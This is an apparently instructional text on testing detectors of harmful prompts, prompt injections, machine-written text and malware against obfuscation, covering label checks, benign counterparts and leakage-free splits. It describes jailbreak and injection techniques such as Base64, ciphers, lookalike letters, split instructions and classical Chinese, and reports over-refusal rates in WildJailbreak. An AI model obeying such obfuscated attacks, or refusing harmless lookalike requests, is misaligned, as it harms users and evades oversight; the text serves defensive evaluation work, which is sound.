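Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings at which Big Transfer did worst, so their benchmark may exaggerate how badly Big Transfer and similar models perform on obfuscated images. Models with the same design or training data tend to make the same mistakes, and a different kind of model may do much better at the same settings. The scores fit this explanation, since Big Transfer is only slightly behind ViT-B8 on clean images but far behind on the held-out obfuscations. However, ViT-B8 could also be the more robust model. Repeating the search with ViT-B8 as the reference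 would help show which explanation is right.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with ordinary test sets for four language tasks and used one model, the adversary, to remove the easy examples. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the text, deleted the test examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until there was little more to delete. They did this with each of 18 models as the adversary and tested all 18 on every resulting set.

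Almost every model scored lower on the filtered sets. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model fell several places when it was the adversary, and none rose. Phang and colleagues note that some reshuffling is expected when all scores are close to guessing, but that can't explain why models did so consistently badly on the sets filtered with them.

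Human labellers had also disagreed most on the examples that survived the filtering. Some of these examples may be difficult, and others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. An evaluator who keeps every example that a strong model gets wrong will therefore collect labelling errors along with the hard cases.

Filtering selects examples more strongly than tuning does. Phang and colleagues deleted examples that the adversary handled easily, whereas Stimberg and colleagues kept every image and used the reference model only to set the obfuscation strength. The image benchmark is therefore probably less biased, though nobody has measured the bias.

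Using several reference models to select examples helps. Wang and colleagues kept a scripted example only if it fooled BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. The resulting test was also hard for models not used in the selection. ELECTRA, for instance, averaged 41.7%, below the 50.2% of a separately trained RoBERTa. But a set that contains only successful attacks can't be used to measure how often a manipulation succeeds. Evaluators who want to measure recall should keep every valid example, whether or not it fools a model, and set the manipulation's strength using several unrelated models, excluding the detector under test.

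### RAID, a benchmark built without a reference model

Dugan and colleagues collected 14,971 human-written documents in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry, and had 11 language models write matching texts, usually from the title alone. By varying the generation settings, they produced 509,014 machine-written texts. They then applied 11 attacks to every text, including the human-written ones, without tuning the attacks against a detector. This brought the total to nearly 6.3 million texts.

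Six of the attacks change characters or layout. They swap upper and lower case, insert invisible spaces, add ordinary spaces, replace letters with lookalikes, shuffle digits or add paragraph breaks. The other five change words. They introduce British spellings or common misspellings, delete articles, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the whole text with a language model built for paraphrasing.

The table shows the 2024 results for six detectors on six of the attacks. Each figure is the change in recall from the unmanipulated text, at a false positive rate of 5%. "GPT-2 detector" is the older detector built to recognise GPT-2's output.

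| Attack | Best result (percentage points) | Worst result (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | GPT-2 detector, +16.2 | GLTR, −15.4 |
| Synonyms | GPT-2 detector, +22.7 | Binoculars, −36.1 |
| Misspellings | RADAR and GPTZero, −1.4 | GPT-2 detector, −17.2 |
| Lookalike letters | GPTZero, −0.3 | Originality, −75.7 |
| Extra spaces | Originality, −0.1 | GLTR, −16.8 |
| Deleted articles | RADAR, −3.0 | GPT-2 detector, −23.5 |

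The GPT-2 detector would have looked robust in a test that used only paraphrases and fragile in one that used only misspellings. GPTZero was the steadiest overall, losing at most 5.5 points on any attack in the table. RADAR, whose developers had trained it on adversarial examples, lost 11.6 points on lookalike letters and less than 5 on every other attack.

Some of the largest drops came without any attack. Adding a repetition penalty, which makes a language model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared, lowered recall by up to 38 points. On news articles, Binoculars caught 100% of the text GPT-4 wrote when always choosing the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of the text Mistral wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty. A test that alters only finished text would miss this easy way to evade a detector.

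These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the machine-written text comes from models released by 2023. *RAID* has a public leaderboard for newer detectors, which ranks those trained on its data separately, and the labels for part of the test set are not public. Dugan and colleagues still expected developers to specialise in the benchmark. The 11 attacks are public, so a newer detector may score highly only because its developers prepared for them.

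### What has to stay the same

Label preservation means that a manipulated example still belongs to the class of the original, which is not quite the same as keeping its meaning. Morris and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes Early Modern English from modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but may change its correct label. In *RAID* the label depends on who wrote the text, so shuffling the digits in a machine-written article makes its facts wrong but doesn't change its label. It is less clear whether a human-written article keeps its label after a language model paraphrases it, because much of the wording then comes from the model.

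An example can also keep its label without looking natural. Morris and colleagues list four requirements that an attack on text might have to meet: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters and no sign of tampering. Which of them apply depends on the attacker. People who download a pirated document, for instance, may know that someone has altered it and not mind. Obfuscated examples must always keep their labels, but they need to be grammatical or show no sign of tampering only if the threat model requires it.

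Attacks that search for edits that change a classifier's answer are especially likely to make the original label wrong. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success. But many human readers would also call the edited review negative, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

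### Checking labels with people

The most general check is blind labelling. People see the manipulated examples mixed with unmanipulated ones and assign a class to each, without knowing the original label or the detector's output. Wang and colleagues had five people label each scripted example and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. To qualify, labellers had to get 85% of a practice batch right.

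The unmanipulated examples show how often labellers disagree with the official label even when nothing has been changed. When Wang and colleagues tested their qualified labellers on 100 such examples per task, the majority vote matched the official label 85% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. If labellers reject 20% of the manipulated examples and 10% of the originals, the manipulation accounts for only about half of the rejections among the manipulated examples.

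*Adversarial GLUE* states in its abstract that around 90% of automatically generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human labellers. The paper's own breakdown for five word-level attacks supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples before human review, because they failed to fool all three reference models or changed too many words. Human labellers then rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they judged, depending on the task. In roughly 18% to 31% of the judged examples, the labellers agreed on a different label from the original. They rejected the others because they couldn't agree on a label. Examples made with typos had the lowest rejection rate, at 22% to 54%.

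Even these lower figures may not apply to automatic manipulations in general, because the labellers saw only examples that had fooled three models. An example whose correct label has changed is particularly likely to appear to fool a good model. Simple rules such as encodings should preserve the correct label much more often. The finding is still a good reason not to trust unchecked synonym swaps.

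Evaluators can also show people the original and the manipulated text side by side. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether the two are "similar", because people may say yes to texts that differ by one crucial word. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Side-by-side comparison is good at finding lost meaning, but seeing the original may help readers make sense of a manipulated text they couldn't have understood alone, a problem that blind labelling avoids.

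Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's automatic checks until human readers generally agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They required closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the lost successes were valid, since a strict filter also removes good examples. Even so, claims about an attack's strength, or a detector's weakness to it, can depend heavily on what the evaluator accepts as a valid example.

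### Decoding, running and asking the chatbot

A program can do most of the checking for encodings by decoding every example and comparing the result with the original, which catches truncated strings and broken characters. The same method works for lookalike letters and invisible spaces if the evaluator has a table of the substitutions. Some changes are not fully reversible. When a script replaces "o" with "0", for example, a decoder can't always distinguish the new zeros from zeros in the original, so an exact comparison may fail on a text that any reader would understand.

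A manipulated program should still do what the original did. Evaluators can run both in an isolated environment and compare the files they write, the connections they open and the other programs they start. If the original does nothing there, perhaps because it detects the test environment, the comparison can't show that the manipulated copy works. For source code, running the same tests before and after the change will catch many mistakes, but only on the inputs the tests cover.

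Obfuscated harmful requests need two checks. First, labellers read the decoded text to judge whether the prompt still asks for the harmful thing. Paraphrasing can turn a request for instructions to break into a particular system into a general question about computer security. The second check is whether the chatbot can understand the prompt well enough to give a harmful answer. This requires sending the prompt to the chatbot with the detector switched off.

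An example that fails the second check can still be valid. If the chatbot interprets the request correctly but refuses it, its safety training has worked and the example is still positive. If the chatbot can't interpret the prompt, the example shouldn't count towards a claim about stopping harmful answers. Testing the prompt on a version of the chatbot without safety training helps to tell these cases apart.

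Obfuscation can also make an answer worse without preventing it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automatic grader that scores both whether a chatbot complies and how useful its answer is. Many published attacks scored lower on it than on earlier graders, which had focused on compliance. To find out why, the researchers applied the attacks to a model with no safety training to make it refuse, and to harmless questions. In both cases, attacks that were better at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. Unusual encodings often appeared to be especially damaging to answer quality.

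That finding may no longer hold for the best attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 attacks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and concluded that the strongest attacks reduce the models' ability only slightly. Evaluators therefore have to check the answers for the particular chatbot and obfuscation they are testing.

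### What invalid examples do to recall

Suppose a detector flags 280 of 400 manipulated positive examples, an apparent recall of 70%. A label check then finds that 80 of the 400 are invalid. Recall on the valid examples could be anywhere from 62.5% (200/320), if the detector flagged all 80 invalid examples, to 87.5% (280/320), if it flagged none of them.

More generally, if a detector flags F of N examples and I of the N are invalid, its recall on the valid examples is between (F − I)/(N − I) and F/(N − I), cut off at 0% and 100%. This range widens quickly as I grows.

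| Invalid examples out of 400 | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| 40 | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| 80 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 120 | 57.1% | 100.0% |

These ranges exclude sampling error, but they are already wide enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival detector flags 260 of the same 400 examples, so its recall seems 5 points lower. If 80 of the examples are invalid, and the first detector flagged 50 of those while the rival flagged 10, then recall on the valid examples is 230/320 (71.9%) for the first and 250/320 (78.1%) for the rival.

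An evaluator who has checked every label can remove the invalid examples and calculate recall on the rest. If checking all 400 is impractical, she can check a random sample of the flagged examples and another of the missed ones. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled flagged examples are invalid, and 25 of 60 sampled missed ones are. Then about 252 of all 280 flagged examples are valid, and so are about 70 of all 120 missed ones, which makes recall roughly 252/322, or 78%. The labellers shouldn't know which sample an example came from, or they may be too quick to label the detector's misses invalid.

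In that example, the missed prompts are invalid more often than the flagged ones, as one would expect if a paraphrase sometimes removes the harm and the detector correctly lets the result through. The apparent 70% then understates recall. The measured figure can also overstate recall if the obfuscation turns some prompts into gibberish and the detector flags all gibberish, because those prompts are counted as detections even though they no longer contain a harmful request.

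Removing invalid examples can also change the mix of obfuscations in the test set. If the check removes half the examples of a strong obfuscation but hardly any of a mild one, the overall recall mostly reflects the mild one. Evaluators should therefore report, for each obfuscation, how many examples they made, how many were valid, and the recall on the valid ones.

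## Obfuscating harmless examples too

Suppose every harmful prompt in an adversarial split is valid and encoded in Base64, while the harmless prompts are in ordinary English. A detector can then score perfectly by flagging any prompt in Base64, even if it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Such a detector is easy to build. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token. Common English words often have their own token, but encoded text breaks into short pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser split 613 characters of English into 128 tokens (4.8 characters each), but the same passage took 294 tokens (about 2.1 characters each) after a cipher had shifted every letter by three places. *Broken-Token* encoded roughly 20,000 prompts, most of them ordinary, in five ways. A threshold on the average distinguished each kind of encoded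 prompt from the originals with at least 99.1% accuracy. This threshold doesn't depend on what a prompt asks for, but it would look like a nearly perfect detector of harm on a split where only the harmful prompts are encoded.

### The four-cell design

To rule this out, evaluators need benign counterparts, which are harmless examples obfuscated in the same way as the harmful ones. The test then has four cells: plain harmful, plain harmless, obfuscated harmful and obfuscated harmless. The table shows how five imaginary detectors would behave in each.

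| What the detector flags | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Obfuscated harmful | Obfuscated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in any form | Flags | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Plain harmful requests and everything obfuscated | Flags | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Everything obfuscated and nothing else | Passes | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Plain harmful requests only | Flags | Passes | Passes | Passes |
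| Everything | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |

Only the obfuscated harmless prompts distinguish a detector that recognises harm in any form from one that flags plain harmful requests and everything obfuscated. If a detector flags obfuscated harmless prompts, its false positive rate on the plain harmless ones shows whether the obfuscation causes the errors or the detector flags harmless prompts of every kind. Similarly, if it misses obfuscated harmful prompts, its recall on the plain harmful ones shows whether the obfuscation causes the misses.

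Real detectors fall between these extremes, so evaluators should report recall and the false positive rate separately for plain and obfuscated inputs, at the same threshold. For example, when Oblakov and colleagues obfuscated both harmful and harmless requests, their guardrail's false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%.

The harmless prompts also have to resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on guardrails for AI agents, pairs a risky example with a harmless one for each of several obfuscations. In the Base64 pair, the risky prompt is a request to decode and execute a string, and the harmless one is a request to decode and display it. In the URL-encoding pair, the risky prompt contains the words "injection attack" in plain text. These pairs are good illustrations, but a detector could classify them correctly without decoding anything. In a test,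 both prompts should have the same text around the encoded string, so that they differ only in the string's decoded content.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a closer match between harmful and harmless examples. Some attackers rewrite harmful requests in classical Chinese, so its examples include both harmful and harmless prompts in that style. A request for help making an explosive and a harmless question about physical danger read almost the same, so a detector can't use the archaic style to tell them apart.

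*Gandalf the Red* (2025) includes a hand-written list of harmless borderline prompts, such as a request to convert the word "BINGO" to Base64 and a student's question about a cipher. These two prompts discuss encoding in plain English, so they can reveal a detector that reacts to the word "Base64", but they can't show how it treats encoded text.

### A detector trained on 24 extra examples

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how badly a test can mislead without the fourth cell. Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model often used for classification, to detect prompt injections. All 5,441 prompts are synthetic, and most consist of a task, such as summarising, and a short document in quotation marks, with an extra instruction inside or after the document. The label depends on the action requested in that instruction. The instruction's position is a weak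 predictor of the label, since a rule that calls every instruction inside the quotation marks malicious is right only 54.4% of the time. Some harmless prompts also contain typical attack words such as "ignore" and "override".

The detector classified every prompt correctly on a random split of the training data, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. For a harder test, Akhi withheld three types of attack from training: encoded instructions (Base64, hexadecimal, reversed text, ROT13, or letters swapped for digits and symbols), instructions split between two variables that the chatbot has to join, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to an average of 75.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Flagging everything would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector caught every attack of the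 types it had trained on and 88.1% of the split instructions, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

Akhi then added 24 of the withheld attacks, 15 encoded and 9 split, to the training data and tested on the remaining encoded and split attacks and 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and adding 48 or 120 attacks did no better. Changing the amount of ordinary training data or the size of the model made no consistent difference.

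Accuracy also rose on a test with unseen templates, from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack. These attacks used introductory phrases, encodings, connecting words and variable names that were absent from the 24 examples. The result would be stronger evidence that the detector could handle new obfuscations in a known family if some of the 418 harmless prompts had also been encoded or split. None was, so a rule that flagged every encoded or split prompt and nothing else would have scored 100% on both tests.

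Akhi checked for this with 200 further prompts in new structures, such as binary, URL encoding and the data format JSON. Each type had 50 malicious and 50 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each detector classified correctly. ProtectAI v2 is a public detector built on the same language model.

| Prompts | Akhi's detector without the 24 examples | Akhi's detector with them | ProtectAI v2 |
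|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% | 88.0% |

The 24 examples raised detection of malicious encoded prompts by almost 73 points, but accuracy on harmless ones fell by almost 83. Overall accuracy on encoded prompts therefore fell from about 58% to 53%, hardly better than chance. For split prompts it fell from about 86% to 68%. The detector had learned to treat the form as a sign of an attack, because its training data contained no harmless prompts in that form.

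ProtectAI v2 had the best score on Akhi's main test, at 93.6%, and caught all 300 encoded attacks there. But when harmless prompts are included, its accuracy on encoded prompts in new structures is only 55%, compared with 94% on split prompts. The words of a split instruction are still readable, whereas a model of this size may be unable to decode Base64 or binary, and so could judge encoded prompts only by their form. If so, adding harmless encoded prompts to the training data, as Akhi plans to do, might stop the detector from flagging nearly all of them, but it wouldn't help the detector tell which are harmful. The provider might have to decode the text first.

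The exact percentages are uncertain because each row of the table has only 50 prompts, built from five structures. The results for Akhi's detector are averages over three training runs. If a detector gets 5 of 50 prompts right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 21%. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the fall from 92.0% to 9.3%, but the synthetic prompts may not represent real ones. On a public set of human-written prompts, Akhi's detector, without the 24 examples, caught only 22.2% of 60 injections.

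### Packing as a stand-in for malware

Malware researchers had already found the same problem with packing. For *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 unpacked benign, 12,647 packed benign and 33,681 packed malicious. They first trained a classifier only on malware and unpacked benign programs. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs, but 23.40% of packed benign programs.

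The researchers then packed the whole collection themselves with nine widely used packers. On these files, a classifier trained without packed benign programs flagged 99.76% of the packed benign ones. As they replaced unpacked benign programs in the training data with packed ones, this rate fell to 16.03%. Replacing all of them, however, makes the classifier worse on unpacked programs. In the original collection, the false positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as the training data included fewer of them.

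The benign counterparts need the same packers as the malware, in similar proportions, because having some packed programs in both classes isn't enough. In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used four packers for the benign training programs and the other five for the malware, then swapped the two groups of packers in the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, because the classifier had learned to associate each packer with a class.

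Recall alone doesn't show whether a classifier works on an unfamiliar packer. The researchers held out one packer at a time, trained on the other eight and tested on programs packed with the ninth. Recall was between 95.5% and 98.0% for every packer, but the false positive rate ranged from 5.16% for Petite to 83.06% for kkrunchy. An evaluator who tested only malware would miss the false positives and conclude that the classifier worked well on all nine packers.

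The classifier relied heavily on version information and traces of embedded archives as signs that a program was benign. Most packers preserve both, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that kkrunchy strips the version information. PECompact and tElock, two other packers with high false positive rates, had failed to pack most of the benign programs with archive traces, so fewer of their benign samples had those traces. When these signs were missing, the classifier tended to call the program malware.

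Packers can also fail more often on one class than the other. PECompact worked on 84% of the malware but only 33% of the benign programs. The remaining benign programs may have been of a different kind, which could give a detector another shortcut. Evaluators should therefore compare the two classes again after obfuscation, for example by file size and program type.

Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, the researchers sent packed benign and malicious programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They looked at six engines that used machine learning without running the files. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged 66% to 91% of the malware and 67% to 92% of the benign programs. The engines may have improved since then, but researchers often used VirusTotal's verdicts as labels, so datasets from that period can still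 contain the errors. A packed benign program could be labelled as malware, and a detector that flagged it would be scored as correct.

### WildJailbreak's four types of prompt

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) applies the four-cell idea to training data. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has 50,050 plain harmful prompts and 50,050 plain harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects. The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and had language models use them to rewrite the plain prompts. This produced 82,728 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. One of the harmless prompts is a question about discrimination against left-handed people, written with code words and an instruction for the chatbot to ignore its existing rules.

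The researchers then trained a language model with seven billion parameters on different parts of the dataset and tested it on 2,000 new harmful jailbreaks and 250 new harmless lookalikes. The experiment measures a chatbot's refusals rather than a separate detector's flags, but the confound is the same.

| Safety training data | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
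| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful prompts | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Harmful jailbreaks | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Both harmful types | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% |

If the test had contained only harmful jailbreaks, training on the two harmful types would have looked best. But the model trained that way also refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. Training on all four types let through slightly more jailbreaks but almost eliminated the unnecessary refusals. The training data already included the tactics used in the test, so the results show only that the model could handle new prompts made in the same way.

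The weighting of the combined score also matters. The researchers gave the harmful and harmless sets equal weight, so the model trained on both harmful types scored 72.7% and the model trained on all four types scored 98.4%. There were eight times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so if every prompt had counted equally, the models would have scored about 94% and 98%.

### When to leave the benign examples alone

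Some evaluators deliberately obfuscate only one class. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text, with 12 attacks and 26 detectors. The platform alters only the machine-written texts, which the researchers describe as common practice. They argue that altering human writing would distort it unnecessarily, and that leaving it alone gives a clean comparison between original and attacked machine text. The platform also keeps each detector's threshold the same for both.

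Obfuscating only the machine-written examples is reasonable for measuring how much machine-written text a detector still catches after an attack. Someone trying to evade a detector has a reason to alter a machine-written essay, while most people have no reason to insert invisible characters in their own. For paraphrasing by a language model, there may be no valid harmless counterpart, because human writing that a model has paraphrased is no longer clearly human-written.

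Other attacks resemble things people do in their own writing, such as misspelling words, leaving out articles when writing in a second language, or copying text from PDF files with stray spaces. A test like *MGTEVAL*'s doesn't measure how often a detector mistakes such writing for machine text. AUC doesn't measure this either, because it would compare attacked machine text with unaltered human text, and a detector would score higher if it responded to the attack itself. *RAID* alters the human-written texts as well, so it can be used to measure these false positives.

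Leaving the benign examples unaltered is riskier if the detector was trained on obfuscated positives. Akhi's detector flagged 8% of harmless encoded prompts before it was trained on encoded attacks and 90.7% afterwards. A sensible compromise is to keep the unaltered human texts as the main benign set and add a second set of altered ones, using only attacks that clearly preserve the label. Li and colleagues could then still make their clean comparison.

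### Removing the harm and keeping the form

Evaluators can also start from a harmful example, remove the harm and change as little else as possible. A harm detector should then stop flagging the example. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* to test probes that read a language model's activations. They trained the probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

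The probes scored at least 98.6% on the original data but only 8.0% to 37.0% on the cleaned requests. All the cleaned requests were meant to be harmless, so the probes wrongly flagged 63.0% to 92.0% of them. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of safe prompts with dangerous-sounding vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

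The result depends on GPT-4o having removed the harm. If it had often failed, a faithful paraphrase would have kept the remaining harm, and accuracy shouldn't have recovered so strongly. Awkward wording is a more serious alternative explanation. The prompt asked GPT-4o for similar-sounding words, which can produce phrases like "make a bread", and the paraphrasing probably smoothed them out. Some of the false positives may therefore be caused by the strange English. They are still false positives, but they would be weaker evidence of how the probes treat well-written harmless requests.

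Wang and colleagues used plain text, but the same method can produce closely matched harmless versions of harmful prompts for an obfuscation test. An evaluator replaces only the harmful part of a prompt, checks that the new version is harmless, and encodes both versions with the same wrapper. She can then count the pairs in which the detector flags the harmful version and passes the harmless one. A detector that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero.

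### How common harmless obfuscation is

The false positive rate on obfuscated harmless inputs matters more when many legitimate inputs are obfuscated, which varies greatly between domains. Aghakhani and colleagues examined three years of files from an antivirus company's customers and found packing in 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign programs. They also cite a study of three million downloads in 2014, which found known packers in 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones. A detector that flagged all packed software would therefore flag too many benign programs to be usable.

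The effect of false positives also depends on what counts as obfuscation. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) studied scripts on the 100,000 most popular websites and found that 38% were minified (shortened by a tool, for example by removing spaces), but less than 1% were obfuscated to make them hard to understand. Flagging minified scripts would disrupt much of the web, far more than flagging obfuscated ones would. A single false positive rate for "transformed scripts" would hide this difference.

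Chatbot users also have harmless reasons to send encoded text. A programmer may paste a Base64 string from an error message, for instance. Akhi doesn't estimate how often this happens, and a provider would have to measure it in its own traffic. If a share b of harmless prompts is encoded, the overall false positive rate is

(1 − b) × (rate on plain prompts) + b × (rate on encoded prompts).

The table applies this to a million harmless prompts, assuming a false positive rate of 1% on plain prompts and 90.7% on encoded ones. The 90.7% is the rate for Akhi's detector after the extra training.

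| Share of harmless prompts that are encoded | Plain prompts flagged | Encoded prompts flagged | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 907 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 45,350 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 453,500 | 45.9% |

At 0.1%, the overall rate barely changes, so a provider that monitored only this rate might never notice that it was blocking nearly all harmless encoded prompts. The errors would fall repeatedly on the same users, who would notice them. The rule from *Broken-Token* had a similar problem with language, confusing ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded text until Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokeniser to tell them apart.

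The provider also needs to know what proportion of encoded prompts are harmful. Suppose it receives 1,000 harmless encoded prompts and 100 harmful ones. At the rates for Akhi's detector, the provider would flag 907 of the harmless prompts and 96 of the harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. If it instead received 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, more than nine flags in ten would be correct.

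Blocking all encoded prompts may then be sensible, especially if a blocked user can resend the request in plain text. A false positive does more damage when an antivirus program quarantines a company's payroll software. A provider that blocks encoded text should describe the detector as a filter for encoded text, and shouldn't cite its recall as evidence that it detects harmful requests.

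## Keeping test material out of training

A high test score is weak evidence of how a detector will handle new inputs if it trained on examples very similar to the test set. Akhi's detector made no errors on a random split in which most test prompts began exactly like a training prompt. Leakage occurs when test material, or something that reveals its labels, reaches training or tuning. It is also common outside detector research. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Adversarial splits are especially prone to leakage because each original can have many manipulated versions.

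### Split first, then manipulate

Suppose an evaluator has ten harmful requests and makes three versions of each: plain text, Base64 and lookalike letters. She then picks 6 of the 30 examples at random for the test. The table compares one possible draw with a split in which she set aside two requests for the test before making any versions.

| Request | Plain | Base64 | Lookalikes | Split by request |
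|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | **Test** | Training | Training |
| 2 | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| 3 | **Test** | Training | Training | **Test** |
| 4 | Training | Training | **Test** | Training |
| 5 | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| 6 | Training | **Test** | Training | Training |
| 7 | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| 8 | **Test** | Training | **Test** | **Test** |
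| 9 | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| 10 | Training | Training | Training | Training |

In the random draw, all six test examples have another version of the same request in training. This is typical, since each test example has a 97.5% chance (1 − 5/29 × 4/28) of having another version there. A detector that memorised request 4 in training could therefore seem robust to lookalike letters. Splitting by request also gives six test examples, but keeps all versions of their requests out of training.

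Image researchers have made the same mistake with Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits rotated to six different angles. They use it to test whether a classifier can handle a new angle, but the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) regard this as leaking test data, so they gave each angle its own digits.

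A group should include everything derived from the same original, such as paraphrases, translations and harmless counterparts. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of classifiers that judge chatbot answers, each question appears up to 16 times because 16 chatbots answered it, and again for different attack techniques. The study keeps all rows with the same question on the same side of the train/test split. *RH-Detect* (2026) found that several of its sources use the same prompt for both positive and clean examples. Splitting such a pair between training and test data can even lower the score if the detector has learned to associate the prompt with the opposite label.

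### A procedure for cutting the split

The order of the steps matters more than the software:

1. Remove exact duplicates and give every original an identifier that all its versions will inherit.
2. Group originals that belong together, such as matched harmful and harmless requests or messages from one conversation.
3. Assign each group to training, validation or test. If the claim is about new sources or later attacks, assign whole sources or periods.
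4. Reserve for the test any templates, generators and obfuscations that the claim describes as new.
5. Make the manipulated versions separately within each part.
6. Search for near-duplicates across the parts, correct any errors, and freeze the files.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) follow much of this procedure for prompt-injection detectors. They put every paraphrase and obfuscated version of an original in the same part, and made their 405 obfuscated attacks only from test prompts. They also published each file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But their attack data include prompts encoded with Base64, ROT13 or Unicode substitution, so the lookalike letters in the obfuscated set may not be new to a detector trained on those data. The set is therefore a better test of generalisation to new prompts than to new obfuscations.

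When each prompt wraps a request in a template, the templates need their own split. If an evaluator reserves 20 of 100 requests and 2 of 10 templates, only 640 of the 1,000 possible prompts combine a training request with a training template. Another 160 have a new request in a known template, 160 have a known request in a new template, and 40 have a new request in a new template. The two sets of 160 must stay out of training, but the evaluator can use them to tell whether new requests or new templates cause errors. *The Model's Tell* (2026) uses this design for attacks that try to extract private text from a chatbot, and reports separate results for new content, new attacks and both at once.

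A generator (whatever produced the examples, such as a language model or a team of writers) can leave a recognisable style in them. Shire and Kim added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data of two detectors. This almost eliminated false positives on harmless test prompts that they had curated in a similar way, but the false positive rate on security-related prompts from public collections stayed far above their 10% target. If they had tested only on prompts they curated themselves, they would have missed the remaining false positives.

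### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much scores fall when a detector was trained on nothing from the test's source. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and ordinary emails and questions. Of these prompts, 47% were malicious. His detectors were probes trained on a language model's activations. For most results he merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17.

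He first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. He then used leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), which holds out each dataset in turn:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the held-out dataset, f is the detector and Metric is any score, such as accuracy. Fomin pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets to calculate an overall AUC.

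| Language model the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

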